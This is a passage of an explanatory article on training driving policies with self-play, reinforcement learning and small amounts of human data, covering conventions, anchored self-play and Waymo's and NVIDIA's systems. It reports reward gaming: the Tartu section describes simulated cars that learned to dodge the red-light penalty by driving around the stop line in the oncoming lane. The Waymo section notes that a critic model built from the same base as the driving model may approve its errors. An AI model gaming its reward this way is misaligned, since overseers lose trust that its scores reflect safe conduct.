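Training with a cloned human may instead help simply because the clone behaves more erratically than a self-play partner, which exposes the agent to more situations. Carroll and colleagues think this explanation is unlikely, partly because a planning program that could handle any situation also did badly when it assumed an ideal partner. But they accept that enough variety might recover most of the lost performance. Each of their agents learned only one kitchen, and they suggest that an agent trained on many layouts might have to learn more general ways to coordinate. Gigaflow, with its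 varied maps and drivers, is much closer to that kind of training.

### Keep left or keep right

Lerer and Peysakhovich studied a simple traffic game with ten agents on a grid. An agent earned 1 point for reaching its goal, and lost 5 for hitting another agent and 0.1 for hitting a wall. Each agent could see only the agents near it. The game had no rule about which side of the road to use.

The researchers trained 20 groups separately. Some learned to keep left and others to keep right. Agents scored well within their own group, but worse when they joined nine agents from a group that kept to the other side. Both conventions were equally good, so the agents could not learn from the reward which one the other group used.

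When training also rewarded agreement with 20 recorded actions, two from each member of the group the agent would later join, the agent usually learned the group's convention. Twenty examples were far too few to learn to drive by cloning alone, but the agent needed them only to identify which of two good solutions the group had chosen.

The number of possible conventions can be much larger. In another experiment, a speaker could use any of 20 symbols to tell a listener which of three landmarks to visit. There are 20 × 19 × 18 = 6,840 ways to give each landmark its own symbol, and speakers and listeners from separately trained pairs could not communicate.

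Self-play can also miss a better convention. In a hunting game, each player could collect plants worth 1 point or try to catch a stag, which gave both players 5 points if they reached it together and nothing to a player who arrived alone. Early in training, neither agent hunted reliably enough for the other to gain by hunting, so both learned to collect plants. Self-play did not find the hunting strategy in any run, but it often did when given enough examples from agents that already hunted.

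In these experiments, the group an agent joins is assumed to have a stable convention already. Human drivers are less consistent, so a few examples might not be enough to predict what a driver at the narrow gap will do. Still, the traffic game shows that a policy trained by self-play can learn to avoid crashes without learning which side of the road other people use.

### The same method in two Diplomacy games

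Diplomacy is a board game in which players move armies and fleets around a map of Europe. Everyone moves at the same time, and in the "no-press" version players cannot talk to each other. In *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021) trained an agent called DORA by self-play, without using human games. They used essentially the same method for a two-player version and the full seven-player game.

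In the two-player version, DORA averaged 87% of the available score in 26 games against top human players, or 78% after an adjustment for luck. But a program trained specifically to find its weaknesses won 90.5% of their games. The zero-sum guarantee applies to an exact equilibrium, which training only approximates.

In the seven-player game, the players' scores still add up to a fixed total, but a player needs temporary allies. An order to support another player's attack works only if it exactly matches the attack, so players have to expect the same plan. A strategy that works well with one set of partners can fail with another.

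Bakhtin and colleagues tested this by placing one agent among six of another type. An agent as good as the rest would score one-seventh, or 14.3%.

| One agent | Six others | Score of the one agent |
|---|---|---|
| DORA | SearchBot, based on human games | 11.0% |
| SearchBot | DORA | 1.1% |
| DORA, first run | DORA, second run | 7.5% |
| DORA, second run | DORA, first run | 3.2% |

Six copies of DORA beat SearchBot badly, so DORA was not simply a weak player. The results suggest that each population had its own way of playing and that an outsider did badly. Even policies from two runs of the same method, with different random starting points, were incompatible.

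A version that started from human games did much better among SearchBots, scoring 36.3%, but scored only 3.2% among DORAs. The SearchBots were programs based on human play, not people, so the test does not show how DORA would do against humans. *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2022) builds on these results by keeping the agent's play closer to that of humans.

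### More practice with the same partners

Driving simulators show a similar gap. Distelzweig and colleagues trained policies by self-play for up to 100 billion steps and tested them at intervals. Policies trained with a simple reward caused almost no collisions when driving among copies of themselves, but about ten times as many among IDM cars. The collision rate among IDM cars did not fall steadily with training. A more complex reward, which included comfort and lane position, widened the gap.

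IDM cars are not human drivers, but the result shows that more practice with copies may not help a policy drive among other kinds of drivers. Cornelisse and colleagues found that, among replayed human traffic, self-play policies caused a collision in 2.1% of scenes, compared with 0.6–0.7% for policies that also used a little human data.

### Who gives way in Tartu

Sisask and colleagues examined the conventions that self-play produces in more detail. They hope to run a policy on a real vehicle in Tartu, Estonia, so they trained it on a map of the city with 436 km of lanes. Each simulated world was a 200-metre square with 32 vehicles, some of them parked. More stationary vehicles stood near the roadside, and pedestrians followed fixed paths.

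The policy was given a map showing where a car on a side road should give way, but no term in the reward directly encouraged it to do so. The map did not distinguish stop signs from the more common yield signs, and the team did not want cars to stop at empty junctions.

The team built 63 scenes in which one car approached on a main road and another on a side road, and the two would collide if neither changed speed. The traffic code gave the car on the main road priority in every scene. Copies of the policy drove both cars and never collided, but the car on the main road gave way in 59% of the scenes.

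When the researchers hid the lines and repeated the test, the order changed in only one scene. Something else, perhaps the cars' speeds or the shape of the junction, must have determined who went first. The policy had learned how to avoid colliding with a copy of itself, but it had not learned the rule people use at that junction.

A person on the main road would usually expect the other car to wait, so they are much like the driver at the narrow gap who goes 90% of the time. The test included no such drivers, so it can't show how often the policy would have noticed in time and braked.

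CARLA provides some evidence because rules, rather than the policy, control its other cars. Sisask and colleagues watched 117 stop-sign violations there. In 62%, the policy had no other car to deal with. In 24%, it stopped for another vehicle, but before or after the sign. In the remaining 14%, it failed to stop and created a dangerous situation.

The policy also got stuck when it tried to pass a vehicle in front while another approached from the opposite direction. Both cars braked and then neither moved, which is the outcome worth 0 to both drivers at the narrow gap. A copy of the policy might have backed down or found a way through, but CARLA's car did not. The researchers conclude that their policies rely too heavily on other vehicles' cooperation.

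The car's behavior at crosswalks was mixed. When a pedestrian stood waiting, the car stopped in 39% of 64 scenes. When the pedestrian was already walking, the car stopped in 14%, passed behind the pedestrian in 71% and drove across in front in 15%. Pedestrians in training never changed pace, so passing behind them made sense there. But a real pedestrian might stop in surprise, in the car's path.

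Other failures had more to do with the reward than with conventions. The training simulator penalised cars for crossing a stop line on red, but the line covered only the lane entering the junction, so some cars learned to drive around it in the oncoming lane. This accounted for about 16% of the 110 red-light violations the team inspected in CARLA. Most of the others occurred because CARLA, unlike the training simulator, also penalises a car that has crossed the line but not fully entered the junction when the light changes.

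The Tartu policies were about a tenth the size of Gigaflow's and drove far worse in CARLA, so larger networks and more training might fix many of their errors. But neither would give a policy an incentive to let main-road traffic go first, because if two copies pass through a junction safely and lose the same amount of time, the reward is the same whichever goes first.

A penalty for failing to give way, the obvious remedy, is hard to define. A car can pull out from a side road without stopping and still leave plenty of room. If the car on the main road then slows slightly, the reward function needs a rule for deciding whether it had to. Sisask and colleagues have not found a general way to do this and suggest learning to give way from human data instead.

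### Training with different kinds of drivers

Another remedy is to vary the training partners, which Gigaflow and the Tartu project do by giving each driver different reward weights. At the narrow gap, a careful driver who loses 10 points in a crash should go only when the other car's chance of going is below 2/13, but that threshold rises to one half for a driver who loses only 1 point. A policy that meets both kinds of driver can't assume that the other car will yield, so it has to watch how that car moves.

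This skill does not depend on a particular convention. A policy that could always tell in time what the person at the gap was about to do would yield when they went and go when they yielded. Against someone who goes 90% of the time, it would average 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 2 = 1.1 points, compared with 0.9 for always yielding. At a left turn, Gigaflow's policy waited if a scripted oncoming car did not yield, which suggests that training with varied drivers can teach some of this skill.

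But varying the weights does not guarantee a variety of conventions. In the Tartu simulations, cars with a crash weight in the lowest tenth of the range were involved in 49% of collisions, although only about 19% of random pairs would include one. The weights therefore produced some reckless drivers, but they change how much risk a driver accepts. Careful and reckless drivers may still agree about who normally goes first, because they all run on the same network and learn together. Lerer and Peysakhovich believe that training against a mixture of partners makes an agent more robust but does not solve the problem of incompatible conventions.

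Researchers have also tried to create partners that follow different conventions. *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) tested one such method, CoMeDi, with 25 people in Overcooked's ring-shaped kitchen, where self-play agents had kept walking into people. Of the four agents tested, only CoMeDi scored higher than an expert human partner's average, and the result was only just statistically significant (p = 0.045).

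Training with a wide range of competent partners may still not expose an agent to the way people behave. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) describes an agent trained with a pool of partners that all aimed for the highest score. When it played with a person who preferred to make tomato soup, the agent ignored that preference and added onions, which made the soup worthless. The training pool also needed partners with preferences other than maximising the score.

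A human driver may prefer to stop and let another car out, even though this delays them and the law does not require it. A self-play driver rewarded only for its own trip has little reason to do this, so the policy may never learn what such a stop means.

TerraZero adds another kind of variety by including rule-based cars in training. Those that follow IDM can be cautious, normal or assertive, and may switch between these styles partway through a drive. The rule-based cars don't learn, so they cannot adopt the policy's conventions, and the policy has to adapt to theirs. But engineers wrote those conventions, so a policy can adapt to them without learning how people drive. TerraZero's benchmark scores don't show how much these cars helped, because its training scenes also included other added hazards.

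### Driving on the left without being taught

In Singapore, a TerraZero policy trained only on maps of US cities scored 0.747 for realism, compared with 0.748 for one whose training maps included Singapore. Wu and colleagues describe this as left-hand driving that emerged without explicit supervision. The result seems at first to contradict the traffic game.

The policy had no human demonstrations of left-hand driving, but the map already specified which side to use. Each lane in TerraZero has a direction of travel, and the policy's input includes the direction of nearby road segments. Cars start in a lane, facing its direction of travel, and their goals lie further along connected lanes.

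The reward also discourages driving the wrong way, by penalising the angle between the car's heading and the lane's direction at every step. With the highest weight used in training, the penalty for driving the wrong way is about 0.8 points a second, while reaching the goal earns 1 point. With the lowest weight, the penalty is only about 0.008 points a second, so the reward alone would not deter every driver. But even drivers with the lowest weight start in the correct lane and have goals they can reach legally.

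The experiment shows that the policy had learned a general way to read a road, which still worked when the layout was reversed. A policy that had simply memorised "keep right" would have failed in Singapore, but this one followed the lanes it was given. Unlike TerraZero's agents, those in Lerer and Peysakhovich's game had to invent a convention, because their grid had no lane directions.

The scores also don't measure how well the policy would share a junction with Singapore's drivers. The policy drove all the vehicles in the realism test, and a separate safety test used log replay. Neither test can show whether a local driver would understand the policy's decision to wait or pull out.

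The Tartu policy also learned some rules that the map and goals made useful. It began 128 scenes in the wrong lane for its next turn, and in 127 of them it moved to the correct lane before turning. The car's target points followed legal routes through the lane network, so being in the correct lane probably helped it reach them. Giving way to traffic on the main road did not help in this way, and the policy did not learn to do it consistently.

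### What the map leaves out

A detailed map can show lane directions, permitted turns, speed limits, crosswalks, signals and the lines where drivers should stop or give way. With suitable rewards, a self-play policy can learn to follow many of these. TerraZero, for instance, penalises cars that run red lights or fail to pause at stop signs, but its reward has no term for which car should go first once two have stopped.

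The law often settles that question, and engineers could try to add the answer to the reward. The law is less specific about how far a car can edge into a junction before other drivers think it is about to go, or how small a gap drivers will tolerate when someone merges. It may not cover who should back up on a street with parked cars on both sides.

Some local habits even contradict the written rule. A policy could train on a perfect map of Pittsburgh and never learn the city's own order of precedence for left turns, because that order shows only in how drivers there behave, not in the lanes or signals.

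## Combining human data with reinforcement learning

A policy cloned from recordings of Pittsburgh drivers could learn their order of precedence, but it would still be poor at recovering from mistakes. RL provides practice at recovering but does not favor the local order over others. Researchers have therefore combined the two methods in different proportions. Some systems learn mainly by imitation, then use RL to correct the policy's weaknesses, while others learn mainly through self-play, with a small amount of human data to guide training.

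### Imitation first, with RL for the hard cases

Lu, Fu and colleagues (2022), in *Imitation Is Not Enough*, trained a Waymo planner on over 100,000 miles of human driving in San Francisco. The planner maximised a single combined objective:

E[r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …] + λ × E[log π(a | o)]

E stands for an average. The first term is the discounted reward that the policy π collects when it drives in simulation. The second term, weighted by λ, is the log-likelihood from behaviour cloning, averaged over the recorded situations o and human actions a.

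The imitation term covers only situations that someone recorded. In ordinary traffic, the policy learns from both this term and the reward. If the car drifts into a position that no recorded driver was in, the policy learns mainly from the reward.

Because imitation supplied the driving style, the reward could be simple. It penalised the car for coming within a metre of another vehicle or the road edge; at half a metre from another vehicle, the penalty was 0.5 points. It had no terms for progress, comfort or traffic rules.

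The team also trained a classifier to predict which scenes would lead to a collision or near miss for an existing Waymo planner, and used it to rank scenes by difficulty. All four policies trained on the hardest 10% of scenes. In the table, a failure is a ten-second scene in which the car hit something or left the road.

| Method | Failures, hardest 1% of scenes (%) | Failures, all scenes (%) | Distance covered, relative to the human (%) |
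|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | 5.79 | 3.64 | 98.1 |
| Closed-loop imitation | 4.21 | 2.45 | 96.6 |
| RL only | 4.33 | 5.60 | 71.1 |
| Imitation plus RL | 2.59 | 2.81 | 87.6 |

In closed-loop imitation, the policy drives in simulation while it learns to match human behaviour. On the hardest scenes, a method combining imitation with RL failed 38% less often than closed-loop imitation and 40% less often than RL alone. Across all scenes, closed-loop imitation did slightly better than the combined method, though the difference is within the variation between training runs. RL helped most in the rare scenes where there was little human driving to imitate.

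The combined policy also covered less distance than either imitation policy, which may partly explain its safety. A small reward for progress made it drive further without a large increase in failures.

All other road users replayed their recordings and could not react to the car, which affected the results too. Lu and colleagues examined 40 failures of the combined policy and 40 of closed-loop imitation. In 15 of the combined policy's failures and six of closed-loop imitation's, a replayed road user ran into the car after the car had left its own recorded path. Many real drivers would have braked. But seven of the combined policy's failures involved straying into another lane, while none of closed-loop imitation's did, and the combined policy's reward did not take lanes into account.

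### Fine-tuning large driving models

More recent systems first use imitation to train a large model that drives from camera images, then apply RL as a separate stage. NVIDIA's *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) describes a model that takes video from the car as input, writes a short explanation of what it will do and why, and plans a path for the next six seconds. Its imitation stages used 80,000 hours of driving from 25 countries and 700,000 video clips with written explanations.

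In the RL stage, the model produces several answers for the same recorded moment, each with an explanation and a path. An answer's advantage is its reward minus the group's average. Three answers with rewards of 1, 2 and 6 would have advantages of −2, −1 and +3, so training would make the third more likely. This algorithm, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), does not need a critic network.

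The reward has three parts:

- a grade from 0 to 5, given by another AI model, for how well the explanation matches a reference explanation;
- a check that the explanation and the path agree, so that a model that announces a stop also plans to brake;
- a score for the path, which penalises collisions, jerky motion and distance from the human's path.

During RL, an extra penalty keeps the model close to its imitation-trained version, so human driving still shapes its behavior and a faulty reward does less damage. The model also plans from recorded moments, so its earlier plans do not affect the situations it plans from.

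*Alpamayo-R1* reports that RL raised the grade for reasoning by 45% and the agreement between reasoning and action by 37%. Both measures were part of the reward, so these gains are weak evidence of better driving. In closed-loop simulation, the reasoning model also had 35% fewer departures from the road and 25% fewer close encounters than a model that only plans paths, but this comparison does not isolate the effect of RL.

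NVIDIA moved the RL stage into closed-loop simulation for Alpamayo 2 Edge, a smaller successor. NVIDIA's *Running AV Reasoning Models Within Onboard Compute and Latency Limits* (2026) reports that this stage improved closed-loop driving by 48.9% over the best version without it, though this relative gain does not show how often the model still fails.

Another model still had much room for improvement after RL. In *Qwen-Drive-1.0* (2026), RL halved the share of scenes in which the car left the road, from 24% to 12%, when tested in AlpaSim, a simulator that reconstructs recorded streets as camera images. The model's at-fault AlpaSim score rose from 0.27 to 0.37. NVIDIA defines this score as the average number of kilometres between incidents, counting departures from the road and close encounters for which the car is responsible, so the fine-tuned model drove about 370 metres between incidents.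 AlpaSim tests can be deliberately hard. For example, NVIDIA chose 75 scenes with dense interactions for Alpamayo-R1.

Imitation is a good starting point for these models because rendered simulators are usually too slow for reinforcement learning from scratch. Object-level simulators are fast enough for training to start with self-play.

### Self-play with a human anchor

An anchor policy is a policy that researchers clone from human data and then freeze. A second policy starts from random parameters and learns by self-play, while its loss function pulls it towards the anchor:

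L = L_PPO + λ × KL(anchor ‖ policy)

L_PPO is the ordinary PPO loss, which falls as the policy makes rewarding actions more likely. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much the two policies' action probabilities differ in the same situation, and is zero when they match. The weight λ sets how strongly the KL term influences training, and if λ is 0, the method becomes ordinary self-play.

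The divergence adds up a term for every possible action a:

KL(anchor ‖ policy) = Σ anchor(a) × ln[anchor(a) / policy(a)]

Suppose a car pulls out ahead. The anchor brakes 80% of the time, the policy brakes 10% of the time, and the only alternative is to carry on:

0.8 × ln(0.8 / 0.1) + 0.2 × ln(0.2 / 0.9) ≈ 1.66 − 0.30 = 1.36

The divergence is measured in nats because it uses natural logarithms. If λ is 0.075, this disagreement adds about 0.10 to the loss. If the policy braked only 0.1% of the time, the divergence would be about 5 nats. The penalty keeps growing as the policy becomes less likely to do something that people commonly do.

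Training applies this penalty in the situations the policy gets into, whereas Waymo's imitation term applied only in recorded ones. The anchor can supply action probabilities in any situation, even when the car is already halfway onto the pavement. Those probabilities may be poor in situations so unlike its training data, but a small λ lets the reward outweigh them.

The anchor also changes the traffic, because the same policy drives every car. At the narrow gap between parked cars, for example, either order of precedence earned the drivers the same average reward, so L_PPO alone doesn't favour either. A weak pull towards the human order could decide which one the cars learn, and each car then does best by following it. This may explain why a small amount of human data can have a large effect.

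### From Human-Regularized PPO to SPACeR

*Human-compatible driving partners through data-regularized self-play reinforcement learning* applied this approach to driving in 2024 under the name Human-Regularized PPO. The anchor learned from 200 nine-second scenes, or 30 minutes of driving. The reward was +1 for reaching the destination, and the simulator removed any car that crashed or left the road. The table shows results on 10,000 new scenes.

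| Training method | Reached destination among replayed humans (%) | Collisions among replayed humans (%) | Collisions among copies (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | 44.0 | 14.4 | 14.1 |
| Self-play | 67.4 | 27.3 | 8.9 |
| Self-play with anchor | 76.3 | 14.7 | 6.4 |
| RL against replay | 71.7 | 19.5 | 13.2 |
| RL against replay, with anchor | 72.7 | 11.4 | 10.3 |

The anchor nearly halved self-play's collisions with replayed humans, but anchored policies trained against replay collided even less often. The 3% advantage for self-play mentioned earlier was in reaching the destination. Anchored self-play collided about as often as the cloned policy but completed far more trips.

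The anchored policy's advantage over ordinary self-play was greater in scenes with more interaction. When a car's path crossed at least one other path, unanchored policies collided with replayed humans 40–65% of the time. The anchored policy's collision rate rose by only about 5–8 percentage points when replayed humans replaced copies of itself, regardless of how many paths crossed. A review of 50 scenes suggested that it also kept more distance from other vehicles and drove more like the recorded drivers.

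Replaying the human actions in the simulator took cars off the road in more than 12% of cases because of errors in the data. The anchored policy left the road in only 2–4% of cases, but this rate rose with λ, so the policy still copied some of the bad actions.

In 2025, *SPACeR* replaced the small anchor with a far more capable one, a SMART model trained on Waymo's public dataset and then fine-tuned with CAT-K. This anchor receives the whole scene and its history, while each car's policy receives only its current surroundings, up to 50 metres away. The policy has about 65,000 parameters, a fiftieth as many as the anchor, and simulates traffic about ten times faster.

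*SPACeR* also reverses the divergence to KL(policy ‖ anchor), which weights each action by how often the policy takes it. In the braking example, this gives 1.15 nats rather than 1.36. The difference is larger if the policy brakes half the time where the anchor brakes only 0.1% of the time, with the reversed version giving about 2.8 nats and the original about 0.7. Reversing the divergence therefore penalizes the policy more for taking actions that people almost never take, but less for dropping actions that people often take.

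The method also rewards each action according to the log-probability that the anchor assigns to it. Without the KL term, this reward did not improve realism. Policies that used it alongside a reward for reaching the destination scored 0.69, compared with 0.70 for ordinary self-play and 0.73 for policies that used the KL term instead. Rewarding the most probable action discourages variety, whereas the KL term encourages the policy to match the full range of human choices. With the KL term, the team could remove the destination reward, and realism rose slightly to 0.74.

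In *SPACeR*'s main comparison, Human-Regularized PPO scored 0.716 for realism, only slightly above unanchored self-play at 0.710, while the new method scored 0.741. *SPACeR* attributes the improvement to a stronger anchor. But training with an anchor of only 300,000 parameters, which scored 0.636, produced a policy that scored 0.732. The anchor's own realism therefore seems to matter little. Its view of the whole scene, or the reversed divergence, may matter more.

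### Thirty minutes of human driving

In June 2026, Cornelisse and colleagues again used small anchors to measure how much human driving data self-play needs. They cloned the anchors from between 10 minutes and 30 hours of data, using only the paths of Waymo's recording cars driven by expert humans. Each anchor then guided 20 billion steps of self-play with the simple reward of +1, −1 and 0. Copies of the policy controlled every road user during training. In *SPACeR*'s main experiments, pedestrians and cyclists had instead followed their recorded paths, so the training used human behaviour from those paths as well as from the anchor.

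The table gives results for 10,000 new scenes. The last three columns are for a single tested car among replayed humans.

| Method | Human driving imitated | Collisions among copies (%) | All collisions (%) | At-fault collisions (%) | Off-road (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SMART | 52 days | 6.1 | 4.4 | 1.6 | 1.1 |
| Self-play | None | 1.0 | 2.7 | 2.1 | 0.6 |
| Anchored self-play | 10 minutes | 1.0 | 3.9 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
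| Anchored self-play | 30 minutes | 0.2 | 2.0 | 0.7 | 1.4 |
| Anchored self-play | 3 hours | 0.2 | 1.6 | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| Anchored self-play | 30 hours | 0.0 | 1.4 | 0.8 | 1.1 |

With 30 minutes of human data, at-fault collisions fell by two-thirds, from 2.1% to 0.7%. SMART imitated 2,500 times as much driving and caused collisions in 1.6% of scenes. Using more than 30 minutes did not clearly reduce at-fault collisions further, because the differences between 0.6%, 0.7% and 0.8% are within the margins of error.

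Other measures improved less or got worse. With the 30-minute anchor, the total collision rate fell only from 2.7% to 2.0%, while the rate of driving off the road rose from 0.6% to 1.4%, so the combined failure rate hardly changed, from 3.3% to 3.4%. Collisions that were not the tested car's fault rose from 0.6% to 1.3%, probably because the anchored car drives more slowly and replayed cars hit it from behind. The at-fault rate is therefore the fairer measure of collisions, but the increase in off-road driving is a drawback.

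The anchored policy took 6.4 seconds on average to finish a scene, compared with 3.8 seconds for ordinary self-play, which drove very fast because discounting favours early arrival. On average, the car trained with ordinary self-play was 13.3 metres ahead of or behind the human driver's position. The anchor reduced this difference to 5.6 metres and the sideways difference from 2.4 to 1.3 metres. In the team's videos, the anchored car also leaves larger gaps, avoids cutting in and yields at junctions.

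Much of the improvement could therefore come from driving more slowly rather than from learning human conventions. A more detailed reward, such as Gigaflow's, might achieve some of this improvement without human data, but the comparison did not include a policy trained with one.

### Milder crashes and more realistic traffic

The anchor also made crashes less severe. Cornelisse and colleagues measured the change in the car's velocity at impact, because it is a good predictor of injury. Changes above 15 mph, where the risk of serious injury rises substantially, occurred in 23.3% of at-fault collisions without the anchor and 2.0% with it. At-fault collisions fell from 213 to 62 with the anchor, so the number of these severe crashes fell from about 50 to one. The largest velocity change fell from 14.8 to 7.4 metres per second (about 33 to 17 mph).

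The study reports an average change of 2.10 metres per second without the anchor and 1.78 with it. But the unanchored policy's reported shares of crashes above 1, 5 and 15 mph imply an average of at least 2.5. At least one of these figures must be wrong or based on a different way of counting crashes, so the exact size of the improvement is uncertain.

On WOSAC, the 30-minute anchor raised realism from 0.680 to 0.725, still below SMART's 0.755. More human data did not raise realism further, and the team suspects that the quality of its cloned anchors limited the gains. *SPACeR*'s results cast some doubt on this explanation, since its policies scored about the same with weak anchors as with strong ones. Although SMART was more realistic, it had more at-fault collisions than the anchored policy.

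The 30 minutes covers only the driving that the anchor imitated. Self-play also took its maps, starting positions and destinations from 50,000 recorded nine-second scenes, or 125 hours of traffic. With the same anchor but only ten scenes for self-play, the at-fault collision rate among replayed humans was 14% rather than 0.7%. Such scenes cost much less to collect than human demonstrations, but developers still need many of them.

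### Does practice against replay work better?

SMART, which learned from recorded human traffic, did much worse among copies of itself than among replayed humans. To test whether its training partners caused this gap, Cornelisse and colleagues used RL to train policies against replayed humans. These policies had at-fault collision rates of 0.2–0.3% among replayed humans, the lowest in the study, but 0.8–1.2% among copies of themselves.

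Training against replayed humans is the best method for avoiding collisions with them, but policies trained this way were tested in the same kind of traffic they had trained in. The anchored policy was never trained with replayed cars, so its collision rate of 0.7% is better evidence that it can handle unfamiliar drivers. It also had few collisions among copies of itself, which at least react to what it does.

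Neither test shows how people would respond to the anchored policy, because the other drivers are either replayed humans, who don't react, or copies of the policy. Cornelisse and colleagues acknowledge that their results may not carry over to real roads. The 2024 work on Human-Regularized PPO suggested having people drive alongside the policy in virtual reality, which would test their reactions safely.

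### Harder scenes

Most recorded scenes involve little interaction, so Cornelisse and colleagues repeated the test on the 200 scenes in which the recording car's path crossed the most other paths. When policies with anchors trained on at least 30 minutes of driving drove among replayed humans, their at-fault collision rate rose to 2.1–2.8%. The anchors still helped, since the rate for ordinary self-play was 4.9%.

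The advantage over imitation largely disappeared in these scenes. With 30 minutes of human data, the anchored policy had an at-fault collision rate of 2.6%, compared with 2.7% for SMART trained on 52 days and fine-tuned with CAT-K. Both figures have a margin of about 0.4 points. The team writes that its policies keep the same lead over SMART here, but its at-fault collision results do not support this. The anchored policy is still far more data-efficient, since SMART's rate was 24.5% when it was also trained on only 30 minutes of data.

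The anchor's benefit was smaller when the other cars followed IDM and could react. At-fault collision rates in the hard scenes were 3.8% for ordinary self-play and between 2.2% and 3.6% for the anchored policies. This suggests that testing with replay alone may overstate the benefit, though it doesn't settle how the policies would do in human traffic.

Cornelisse and colleagues think the short training scenes contain too few difficult encounters. They propose training more often on scenes that are hard for the policy, making some cars unable to see others, and occasionally using the anchor to drive the other vehicles. The last change would make those vehicles behave more like human drivers, though the anchor drives poorly by itself.

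### How good does the anchor have to be?

The anchor cloned from 30 minutes of driving reached its destination without colliding or leaving the road in only 37% of scenes with replayed humans. The policy trained with it succeeded in about 97%. RL evidently corrects many of the anchor's mistakes, but Cornelisse and colleagues do not know how, or how poor an anchor can be and still help. They also do not know how much it matters whether the anchor spreads its probability over many actions or concentrates it on a few.

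There is also a theoretical gap. Researchers who used similar methods in board games knew the true reward, because the rules define winning. The rewards in these driving experiments omit courtesy, comfort and most traffic law, so the experiments rely on the anchor to supply them. The 2024 work points out that no one has shown that the KL term can make up for everything missing from the reward.

A small dataset also limits which habits the policy can learn from the anchor. Thirty minutes of driving contains many examples of ordinary speeds and following distances, but perhaps only a few contested left turns. A local custom that drivers follow only once in several hours may not appear in the recordings at all.

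## What the cars now on public roads are trained on

Developers of road vehicles now commonly use RL, but they nearly always combine it with human driving data. Waymo, Tesla, NVIDIA and PlusAI, which makes software for self-driving trucks, all report using both. Of the six companies in the table, only the Chinese carmaker Xiaomi describes a planner that learned without human demonstrations and has driven on public roads. Xiaomi has reported only tests of this planner.

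| Company | Human driving data | Where RL enters | What works alongside the learned planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | Large, amount not given | Training in simulation | A layer that checks every planned path |
| Tesla | "Millions of video clips" | A stage of training, not described | Automatic braking and a supervising driver |
| Wayve | Under 40 hours in its early days, current amount unclear | First demonstration, current role unclear | A "safety map" that identifies safe paths |
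| NVIDIA | 80,000 hours | A stage after imitation | A second, conventional driving system |
| PlusAI | Over 7 million miles | Simulated traffic and training examples | A layer that screens candidate paths |
| Xiaomi (DriveRL) | None as demonstrations | All of the planner's training | Separate perception, map and route modules |

Much of the information in this section comes from the companies' own blogs, release notes and filings, which are good evidence that a company uses a method but weaker evidence that the method works well.

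### Waymo's driver, simulator and critic

By August 2026, Waymo's cars had driven more than 200 million miles with no human driver, according to Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026). The fullest account of their training is Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025). It describes one large model that Waymo adapts separately for driving, simulating traffic and judging how well the car drove. The adapted models are too big to run in a car or across hundreds of millions of simulated miles, so Waymo distils each into a smaller one.

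One component of the driving model combines readings from cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distance with lasers. Another, trained using Google's Gemini, interprets unusual scenes. If a vehicle ahead is on fire, this component can prompt the car to turn around or take another route even though the lane is clear. A decoder uses the output of both components to predict what other road users will do and propose a path.

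Waymo writes that it relied "heavily" on manual driving data in the past and that its fully autonomous mileage now far exceeds that data. It does not give the amount of manual data or say that it has stopped using it. The 447,000 hours that Baniodeh and colleagues used in their research study are a guide to the scale, but Waymo may have trained its robotaxis on different data.

Waymo now trains its driving model in two loops. In the inner loop, the model learns by RL in simulation, receiving rewards and penalties for its actions. In the outer loop, the judging model, which Waymo calls the Critic, flags poor driving on real trips, and Waymo generates a better alternative for the driving model to learn from. Waymo tests the result in the simulator and with the Critic, then decides through its safety process whether to release it.

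The outer loop resembles imitation learning, but the car learns to copy an improved version of its own driving rather than a recording of a person. Waymo doesn't explain how it produces these improvements, so human judgement may still play a part.

Other vehicles in Waymo's simulator react to the Waymo car. If someone cuts across three lanes of a freeway and the Waymo car swerves or brakes, the traffic around it responds. Waymo considers this essential for reinforcement learning and has found that replaying driving logs is not enough.

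*The Waymo World Model* (Waymo, 2026) describes a newer part of the simulator. This part builds on Genie 3, a Google DeepMind model that generates interactive 3D scenes, and it produces matching camera and lidar readings. Genie 3 was trained on a wide range of videos, so the simulator can show events that Waymo's fleet has never recorded, such as a tornado or an elephant in the road. Engineers can also set how other road users behave, or replay a trip with the car acting differently to see whether it could safely have gone ahead instead of yielding.

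The answer to that last question depends on whether the simulated drivers react as people would. Axios' *Robotaxis are learning to drive in an AI-simulated world* (2026) reports that Waymo cites internal benchmarks for its simulator's realism. Waabi, a rival developer, claims a realism score of 99.7%, and other companies don't share a similar measurement. Waabi's score reflects how closely its robotaxi drives in simulation to the way it drives on the road, which is useful but does not directly measure whether the simulated drivers behave like people.

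The Critic reviews the millions of miles that Waymo's cars drive each week and tens of billions of simulated miles. It looks for unsafe or illegal driving, rough turns and uncomfortable braking. Waymo says that without a good Critic, the driving model risks "grading its own homework". But the two models come from the same underlying model, so they may make some of the same mistakes. If both misread a pedestrian's intentions, for example, the Critic might approve a bad decision. Waymo doesn't publish how it weighs safety against progress or comfort, so outsiders can't apply the checks that Knox and colleagues devised for rewards.

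### The layer that checks every path

A separate system on board each car checks every path the driving model proposes against traffic law and firm limits based on physics. It intervenes if the path breaks a limit or risks a collision. Waymo calls this system independent and says that safe operation at scale requires it.

Waymo describes the layer as "AI-based" and says that it uses techniques such as RL, so it is not simply a list of hand-written rules. Nor is it fully independent of the main model. Waymo explained in 2025 that the model's decoder supplies some of the signals for checking paths. Neither account gives the number of paths that the layer rejects, which would show how much the cars depend on it.

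Waymo justifies the layer by arguing that learned models make unpredictable mistakes. Srikanth Thirumalai, who wrote the company's ten lessons, says in Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) that even the best models still hallucinate, and that nobody can press "refresh" to undo the consequences on the road.

### A careful human as a yardstick

Waymo also uses a computer model of human behaviour to assess how well its cars avoid collisions. Waymo (2026) introduced the model, called ReD (Reference Driver), which represents how a careful and competent person avoids a crash. Waymo developed it with TU Delft, a Dutch university.

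An earlier model, NIEON, focuses on when an unimpaired driver whose eyes are on the conflict would react. ReD also models what the driver believes about other people's intentions, how those beliefs change, and whether the driver brakes, swerves or does both. It can represent both a driver who slows early because a situation looks risky and one who reacts at the last second.

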